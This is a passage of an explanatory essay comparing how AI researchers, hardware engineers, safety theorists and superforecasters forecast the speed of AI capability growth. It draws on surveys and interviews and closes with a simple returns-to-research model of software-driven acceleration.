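# Why machine-learning engineers, hardware engineers and AI safety theorists disagree about how fast AI capability can jump

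## What a jump in AI capability means and who disagrees about it

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, so that years of progress fit into months or less. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the possibility since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly as a thought experiment. It is now a practical question because, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) observes, AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. People who train AI systems, people who design the chips and people who theorize about advanced AI have long disagreed about whether capability could jump in this way, and they still do, although the divisions between them have changed.

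Andrej Karpathy and Daniel Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI but hold nearly opposite views on how fast AI will advance. Karpathy, a co-founder, said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do the intellectual work people do) was at least a decade away and that companies were exaggerating what their systems could do (Fortune, 2025). In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he argued that AGI would blend into the economic growth of about 2 percent a year seen over the past two and a half centuries. Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, argued on the Limitless Podcast that an intelligence explosion is approaching fast. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, he and his co-authors on *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, write that they expect AI to transform the world within a decade.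 They wrote the Asterisk piece with two of their critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect gradual, year-on-year gains.

Karpathy and Kokotajlo are both well informed, and much of their disagreement is real, but some of it comes from answering different questions. Karpathy's decade is his forecast for when AGI arrives, and his 2 percent figure is for economic growth afterwards. Kokotajlo predicts an explosion in AI capability itself, once AI does AI research.

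### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known version dates from the mid-1960s, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted it in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'"

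The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, take ten years to do it, or find each further improvement harder than the last. Most of the later dispute, including a well-known 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about these possibilities.

Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument about what such a machine would do.

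Current definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether people can still take part. Field, Douglas and Krueger, who interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), define it as a process in which each AI builds a more advanced one, faster and better than the last time, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. Chan and colleagues require only that AI compress years of advances into months or less, with or without human involvement. The first definition also includes the phrase "exponential growth", which can mislead because exponential growth doubles at a constant interval, such as every year, while in an explosion the doublings come closer and closer together.

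### Arrival, discontinuity and takeoff

People who argue about a jump in AI capability may be arguing about when human-level AI will arrive, whether a single advance could raise AI capability far above its earlier trend, or how much progress will speed up once AI does AI research. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

The large surveys of AI researchers define AI's arrival as *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "AGI" is a looser term, which affects forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who writes at Planned Obsolescence, has pointed out that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind. Their takeoff then looks longer than it would if they measured it from a stricter milestone.

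A *discontinuity* is a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts, a research group that searches the history of technology for evidence about AI, gives an example in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything over 100 years large.

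By this measure, nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about seven thousand years in energy released per unit of weight. They brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether a technology counts as a jump can depend on the metric. Chess programs never jumped by more than ten years between 1984 and 2018 on the Swedish rating list that AI Impacts used. Of the 38 trends the group examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, but the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain one, so the true rate for technology in general must be lower.

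AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the reasons for expecting AI to be an exception and finds none of them convincing, but calls the question open. It also notes that an intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity, which people on both sides often miss. Each step is only a little faster than the one before, though the whole process might look like a discontinuity to people living through it. *AI 2027* predicts this kind of continuous progress, accelerating sharply around the time AI automates AI research, so the rarity of discontinuities in history is weak evidence against it. A better historical objection, which AI Impacts also raised, is that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world.

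*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long takeoff lasts, not how soon it begins, and writers define them very differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. On that scale, a takeoff that packs years of progress into a few months is only moderate. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed an economic test in 2018, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

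Christiano's "slow" is fast by ordinary standards. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at Karpathy's 2 percent it takes 35 years. AI Impacts checked the idea against estimates of past world output in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It found only two periods in which output had doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. Both fell before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse.

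A hypothetical example shows how the three questions differ. Suppose reaching AI "far beyond human level" takes as much progress beyond HLMI as twenty years would bring at the pre-HLMI pace.

| Forecaster | HLMI arrives | Single jump on arrival | Pace after that | Far beyond human level | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | none | 2 times as fast | 2040 | 10 years |
| Ben | 2045 | none | 40 times as fast | mid-2045 | 6 months |
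| Carla | 2035 | 12 years' worth | unchanged | 2043 | 8 years |

Ana expects AI to arrive early and take off slowly. Ben expects it to arrive late and take off fast, but he still predicts vastly superhuman AI five years later than Ana does. Carla expects a discontinuity with no feedback loop. If the three of them argued about whether AI "will take off soon", each could be right in a different sense of the phrase.

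Cotra notes at Planned Obsolescence that someone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later, because whatever slows AI research after the milestone is likely to slow it beforehand too. But she thinks the mixed positions have become important. She suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk now expect AGI within a few years but expect it to change the physical world only slowly.

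To compare the views, she assumes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, and asks how many years of progress in batteries, materials or robotics would then happen in each calendar year. On the fast view, software feedback produces unfathomably superhuman AI within months, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop gets going only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on, and the transformation takes some years. Most skeptics, by her account, foresee no takeoff and expect research to go modestly faster, or merely to avoid stagnating.

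In July 2025, a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology helped clarify the third question, about acceleration. Toner, Beers and colleagues reported in *When AI Builds AI* (2026) that participants with strong views fell into two clusters, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other a slower rise and an early plateau. They kept talking past each other because they pictured the process differently. In one picture, AI takes over more and more of the research, and the boost to productivity grows from perhaps 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond. In the second, the same automation happens, but the acceleration dies out because each round of research yields too little to power the next. The third applies Amdahl's law from computing, under which speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining part limits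 the pace. If machines did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the whole process would be only ten times faster. The fourth is an expanding pie, in which progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

New evidence may not settle which view is right. Toner and colleagues explain that when an AI model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software that connects the model to the screen. When AI automates another batch of research tasks, people who expect fast progress see a step toward automating all of them. Those who expect slow progress answer that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, and that AI is now closer to a limit on what it can automate.

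### Software, better chips and more chips

AI developers can get more capability from better software, better chips or more chips, and the gains multiply. A company that halves the computation its training method needs, buys chips that are twice as fast and installs twice as many of them can do eight times as much training in the same time. Chan and colleagues count data, algorithms, code and the running of the research itself as software. A developer can put an improved AI system back to work on AI research almost immediately, whereas better or more numerous chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion in AI capability driven by software alone.

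Each group of specialists knows a different factor first-hand. Machine-learning researchers work on the software, chip designers on the quality of the hardware, and the engineers who build chip factories and data centers on its quantity. Theorists tend to study the whole loop. A hardware engineer who denies that AI could make a factory go up ten times faster does not contradict a theorist who thinks algorithms could improve tenfold in a few months, unless better algorithms require more chips. They may well require more, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and much of the disagreement is about how much they need. Authors also use "automating AI R&D" to mean different things. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of hardware where it improves AI, so full automation in their sense is much harder than automating the software work.

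### The groups

*Frontier-lab practitioners* train, build or run models at the companies that make the most capable general AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some are mainly research scientists, who choose hypotheses and design experiments, and others are mainly research engineers, who write the code and keep the experiments running. They often work with new models before the public sees them. *Academic machine-learning researchers* have much of the same training but answer to peer reviewers instead of investors, and mostly have to judge the newest systems without inside access. *Hardware engineers* design AI chips, or build and run the factories, power supplies and data centers needed to make and use them.

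*Conceptual safety researchers*, the theorists in this dispute, study the risks of advanced AI mainly through argument and modelling. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the best known. *Superforecasters* serve as an outside comparison because, as a group, they neither build AI nor theorize about it. They are generalists whom forecasting researchers chose for their measured accuracy, usually on geopolitical questions.

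People move between these groups, and some belong to two at once. Kokotajlo was the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study of economic doublings in 2020, then worked at OpenAI, and wrote *AI 2027* after leaving. Chan's coauthors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that models intelligence explosions. Field and colleagues interviewed seven current frontier-lab researchers, four former ones and nine academics, and put the former researchers in a separate category. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the labs, so the label "practitioner" is not very informative without knowing where the person works.

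Three things might explain why the groups disagree. The first is domain knowledge, since people who do the work may see obstacles, or signs of acceleration, that others miss. The second is selection. People who already believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join a frontier lab or take up AI safety, so a group's opinion may reflect who joined it more than what its members learned there. The third is incentives, since a company raising money, an academic guarding a reputation and a researcher whose field exists because of the risk each have something to gain from a particular answer. The people Field and colleagues interviewed offered versions of all three. Some at the labs credited first-hand experience of how fast things had moved, some mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs, and the more skeptical pointed to investors as an incentive.

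## What each group says in surveys and interviews

In surveys since 2012, the typical AI researcher has considered a sudden jump in AI capability possible but unlikely. Median estimates range from 5 to 15 percent for the chance that machines will far surpass people within two years of matching them. In interviews from 2025, frontier-lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. However, the questions and respondents differed between studies, and none of these studies compares frontier-lab researchers, hardware engineers and conceptual safety researchers on the same question.

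### From human level to far beyond it

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, an easier standard than later surveys used. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated how likely machines were to greatly outperform every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty years.

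| Group | Answers | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |

All four groups thought a two-year takeoff improbable. They disagreed much more about a takeoff within 30 years, to which the most-cited authors gave a 50 percent chance and the AGI conference attendees 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom summarized the poll by writing that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, which poorly describes the most-cited authors' view. The pooled median was as high as 75 percent largely because AGI conference attendees gave 72 of the 170 answers.

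The highest estimates of a fast takeoff came from the AGI attendees, the vast majority of whom did technical work on AI, so the results do not divide neatly into theorists and engineers. The AGI attendees differed from mainstream researchers in their commitment to general AI as a goal, at a time when most of the field worked on narrower problems. Attendees of the philosophy conference, most of whom did no technical work, gave estimates between those of the other two groups and were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, so the poll included no group closely comparable to today's frontier-lab researchers.

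A minority of respondents took a fast takeoff more seriously than the medians suggest. Their much higher figures raised the mean estimate for two years to 19 percent across all respondents, nearly twice the median of 10 percent.

A decade later, a far larger group of researchers gave much the same answer. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 used nearly identical questions but covered only two of those venues, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In each round, some respondents estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. The median for two years was 10 percent in every round. The median for thirty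 years was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in 2022 and 2023.

The match with the earlier poll is less impressive than it looks, because AI Impacts' two-year period starts from a much stronger machine. Its HLMI has to beat human workers at *every* task. A researcher could easily think that Müller and Bostrom's milestone was several years from vastly superhuman AI and that AI Impacts' was close to it. The medians may nearly coincide because respondents paid little attention to the exact starting point.

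### Explosive progress in technology as a whole

Grace and colleagues also asked how likely the worldwide rate of technological progress was to increase dramatically after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance of this happening within two years and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Neither figure changed between 2016 and 2023.

Respondents found an explosion in all technology more likely than vastly superhuman AI, possibly because HLMI would already be cheaper than human labor. Companies could then run huge numbers of machines that were each only slightly better than a person, and together these might speed up research a great deal.

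For the remaining question, respondents directly rated how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in under five years this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer in all three rounds was the middle option, 41–60 percent.

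This answer is compatible with the 20 percent above. The argument allows five years rather than two, and it begins when AI does nearly all research, which might happen well after HLMI if companies and universities are slow to adopt it. Its conclusion is only that the loop *could* cause a tenfold acceleration, which a respondent may accept without expecting it to happen. Each participant also received only one of the three questions, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so the answers came from different people. Grace and colleagues interpret the three results together as showing that the median researcher did not expect a rapid acceleration but thought there was a substantial chance of one.

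These answers stayed stable even though forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed a lot. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which fell on either side of ChatGPT's first year, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers saw evidence that made them expect HLMI sooner, but they did not take it as a reason to expect a faster takeoff. The stability may also be partly due to rounding, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a median can stay at exactly 20 percent while many individual answers shift around it.

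Other answers from 2023 help explain the typical researcher's caution, since someone who expects research to be among the last work to be automated will also expect the feedback loop to begin late. Respondents gave AI even odds of being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042, 19 years after the survey. That is five years before their date for HLMI, so they did not foresee a long period in which AI could do AI research but little else. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers. Scientific jobs came next, with 77.

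Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of several inputs. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the price of computing had fallen less, and least if researchers had put in less effort or algorithms had improved less. If they were right, adding a vast number of artificial researchers would help less than a theorist might suppose. This evidence is weak, because the estimates for the different inputs were fairly close together, and so many people answered 0 or 100 percent that the survey team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

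All these answers predate the coding agents of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, so the 2023 medians show what researchers thought then and should not be treated as their current views.

### How the wording moves the answers

Small changes in a question can move forecasts by decades. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people about AI's arrival in terms of tasks (the HLMI question) and another 774 in terms of occupations. The second question was about *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 and full automation of labor a 50 percent chance only by 2116, though the two dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap was over sixty years in the earlier rounds too.

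The survey team does not know why answers to the two versions differed. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the other version had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may also have imagined companies actually replacing their workers, although the question was about what would be possible.

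The takeoff questions cover the period after HLMI arrives, so answers can depend on what respondents imagine HLMI to be. Someone who imagines a machine that passes every test of individual tasks but remains decades away from replacing whole occupations might reasonably expect little to happen in the first two years, while someone who imagines machines doing every job in the economy will expect more. Their probabilities would differ even if they agreed about how AI research works.

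The question format also affects the answers. Half the respondents received a set of future years and gave the probability of HLMI by each, while the other half received probabilities and gave the years. In 2023, the first group put the 50 percent point for HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The takeoff questions used fixed periods of two and thirty years. If that format also pushes answers later there, the medians understate how quickly researchers expect AI to improve after HLMI. The published results come only from the fixed-period version, so they can't show whether this happens.

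To turn three pairs of years and probabilities into a curve, an analyst has to fit a distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. The takeoff figures don't have this problem, because respondents gave those probabilities directly and the survey team took the median.

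Another team ran a follow-up survey in 2019 but changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts' account of its second round, therefore treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with the other surveys.

### Frontier-lab researchers and academics

The AI Impacts surveys combine university and company researchers in one median. Field and colleagues separated the two groups in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, held in August and September 2025. They spoke to academics, current and former researchers at frontier labs, two scientists at other big technology companies, a startup founder and two people at nonprofits. They counted only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier labs.

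The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research and how clear the path was. They then told participants that some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion, and asked whether they agreed or were skeptical of parts of the idea. Afterwards they placed participants on a spectrum, from those who saw a clear path to automated AI research, to those who saw major obstacles, to those who saw unknown difficulties.

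Most frontier-lab researchers saw a fairly clear path ahead and thought steady, incremental improvement would be enough. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Former lab researchers had mixed views, while most participants from nonprofits and the rest of industry saw major obstacles.

This is the best direct evidence that views in the labs and the universities have diverged, but it is limited. A sample of seven lab researchers and nine academics is too small to support percentages. Field and colleagues also used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to sort the transcripts into categories such as these. A single author identified the themes, so the paper reports no measure of agreement between readers.

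Both groups had exceptions. A professor said he saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because much of it amounted to a huge search over the settings of a model and its training. One frontier-lab researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected the change to be gradual and observable.

As that lab researcher's answer shows, someone can see a clear path to automated research without forecasting an explosion. In 16 of the 25 transcripts, participants expressed some skepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds, usually citing limits on computing power, data or good ideas. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of those 16 worked outside universities. The lab researchers were more confident that the feedback loop would start than that it would be strong.

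Despite the split, most participants (17) described a similar progression over the next few years, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then handles parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Twenty, including at least four of the nine academics, called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so academics who were skeptical about an explosion were not always unconcerned about the risk.

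Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. One lab researcher was watching the time horizon of AI models, expected it to double about every four months, and thought 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas, including in fields outside their training data. A professor in China suggested 10,000 lines of error-free code.

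One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce the kind of idea that changes a whole field, partly because even experts cannot recognize such ideas in advance. Yet the same student expected AI researchers to find significant improvements in training efficiency within one or two years. Much of the dispute between the theorists and the machine-learning engineers is about whether improvements like these would be enough for an intelligence explosion without any field-changing ideas.

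Of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research, half expected labs to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected labs to release them publicly. If labs hold back their best models and release them later, outsiders may see a sudden jump in capability even though people inside the labs saw it improve in small steps.

Opinions may also differ by country, though the evidence is mostly hearsay. The professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there did not think an intelligence explosion was possible and that Chinese companies cared about applications. Even so, in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the others did.

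Events in 2026 suggest that concern about acceleration has become common at the frontier labs. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories called it "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The number of signatories had reached 1,224 by the time Field, looking back on his interviews, wrote at The Attack Surface that self-improving AI no longer looks far-fetched.

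Unlike a survey, a petition attracts people who already agree with it, and the number of signatures does not show what share of the companies' employees would have declined to sign. The signatories also wrote that it is hard to predict how much automation will speed things up, so signing did not commit them to a probability.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This finding has a different limitation, which is that it concerns policy and doesn't show whether respondents expect an intelligence explosion. A researcher could favor a slowdown because of misuse or lost jobs while expecting no explosion, and another could expect an explosion and welcome it.

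Hardware engineers are largely missing from these surveys and interviews. Field and colleagues list no chip designer, factory engineer or data-center engineer among their participants, and AI Impacts recruited people who had published AI research. The hardware engineers' position therefore has to come from their public arguments, and there is no median to compare with those of the other groups.

### Experts and superforecasters on a faster pace

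METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how accurately people predict. Eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become about three times as fast before 2029.

The organizers defined progress in terms of *effective compute*, which combines larger training runs and better algorithms in one number. The increase in effective compute between two models is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer one without changing the algorithms. If the newer model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

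The forecasters had to say whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that it had grown fourfold each year, or about 4,100-fold (4⁶) over the six years. Matching that in two years would require 64-fold growth each year, so a year's progress at the old rate would take four months.

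The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in the supply of computing power was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of AI development most likely to speed up.

METR then asked the forecasters to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The experts' forecast barely changed, to 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent, nearly closing the gap. This suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would become that good at research, and much less about what would follow if it did. The forecasters would have learned little from AI's success at day-long research tasks, because many already expected it by 2027.

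The two groups disagreed more when asked to suppose that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. The groups disagreed even more about how acceleration would affect the world. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap did not close when they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration.

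In their written explanations, experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, and that AGI would transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. The two groups were partly answering different questions, as Karpathy and Kokotajlo were. Here the reason was that the technical definition of the acceleration left open what else would be true of the world.

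With so few participants, one or two changed answers could move either median noticeably. METR calls the results only suggestive and notes that participants differed by orders of magnitude on several questions. All eight experts had some experience of forecasting AI, and five had an advanced degree in a relevant subject or research experience in machine learning. They were not typical AI researchers, so their 20 percent does not measure what engineers think.

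### A larger panel and an easily misread number

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much broader study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23 percent of the panelists to say that the rapid scenario fits best. The institute at first presented this result as if it were a probability, and corrected the wording after a critic objected.

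The 23 percent figure does not mean that experts give rapid progress a 23 percent chance, because forecasters with very different expectations could give the same answer. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 23 of every 100 panel members will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another sees a 23 percent chance that the world will be so transformed that every member chooses "rapid", and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23 percent. The figure also does not measure takeoff, since AI could reach the rapid scenario by 2030 through steady progress.

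In a later round, from November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about measurable signs of an explosion to study the mechanism behind it. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centers to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That growth of about 17 percent a year is fast for heavy infrastructure but not explosive. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83.

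The panelists also estimated when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion, which might happen if AI did nearly all of a company's work. The median expert gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2032, the public by 2031 and the superforecasters by 2033. Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts tended to predict more progress.

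That tendency has at least one important exception. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave even odds by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The superforecasters had been less inclined than the experts in the 2025 pilot to expect a threefold acceleration, but they expected this ability sooner than LEAP's experts did, although the two comparisons involved different experts and different questions.

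### Which answers are comparable

The table gives medians unless it states otherwise.

| Date | Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups of AI researchers and philosophers (Müller and Bostrom) | Chance that machines greatly surpass humans within 2 years of HLMI | 5–15%, depending on the group |
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | Authors at leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | Chance that AI is vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% each time |
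| 2016, 2022, 2023 | The same survey population | Chance of explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% each time |
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | The same survey population | Chance that the explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% each time |
| Aug–Sep 2025 | 7 frontier-lab researchers, 9 academics, 4 former lab researchers (Field and colleagues) | Is there a clear path to automated AI research? | Labs: mostly yes; academics: spread, several seeing major obstacles; former lab: mixed |
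| 2025 | 8 AI forecasting experts, 10 superforecasters (METR) | Chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20%; 8% |
| 2025 | LEAP experts (*Introducing LEAP*) | Share of panelists who will say "rapid" fits best by 2030 | 23% (average) |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters, public (Forecasting Research Institute) | Year with even odds of 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2030; 2028; 2037 |
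| Reported Nov 2026 | AI researchers (Sandle) | Should frontier AI development slow or stop? | More than half in favor |

Groups in the same row answered the same question, so their answers can be compared, though the groups may have joined the study in different ways. The AI Impacts results can also be compared fairly over time, because the questions hardly changed and the survey team found that adding four more venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion.

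Comparisons between rows are much riskier. The AI authors' chance of explosive technological progress and the forecasting experts' chance of a threefold acceleration are both 20 percent, but this is a coincidence. The AI authors considered all technology and assumed that HLMI had already arrived. The forecasting experts considered only AI, did not assume HLMI, and counted only an acceleration completed before 2029. It would be just as misleading to conclude from the AI authors' 10 percent and the lab researchers' clear path that the labs expect a faster takeoff, because Field and colleagues published no probabilities for takeoff.

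## The theorists' case: research that speeds up research

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher gave the argument for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds of being broadly correct. Research effort makes AI more capable, and until recently people supplied nearly all of that effort. The argument is that once AI can do research too, a more capable system supplies more research effort, which produces a still more capable system. Raising and educating a human researcher takes decades, but a company can copy a finished program onto every chip it owns.

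Older technologies had feedback loops as well. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. But people still did much of the design work, so a faster chip sped up only part of the process. If AI replaces people in more and more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

This shows that AI would contribute to its own progress, but not that progress would accelerate. The remaining problems also get harder, perhaps faster than the workforce grows.

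*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centers on what return an AI would get from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. As Field and colleagues summarize Yudkowsky's definition, an intelligence explosion happens when such investments accelerate the returns they bring. He looked for evidence in human evolution, the steady improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. For example, he inferred from millions of years of growth in our ancestors' brains that the benefits of extra intelligence had kept outweighing its drawbacks. This evidence is indirect at best, since our ancestors did not use their larger brains to design their children's brains. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its assumed returns as formulas, so that some could be ruled out using historical evidence.

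Economists and theorists have since done much of this. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software alone could sustain the loop with a fixed stock of chips. Like most recent models, theirs builds on an equation the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

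Let A be the level of software, measured by how much work a company can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. A simple version of the model assumes that

A = R^r

The exponent r is the *returns to research*, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R. If r is 2, doubling total research effort to date quadruples the software level. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple for the software level to double.

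Now suppose AI does all the research, so the effort supplied each month is proportional to A. Doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce is twice as large as it was during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^-(1 - 1/r) times as long as the last.

If r is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and progress accelerates. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes a year.

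| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 | Take longer and longer |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | Always take 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6 | All finish within about 58 months of the start |

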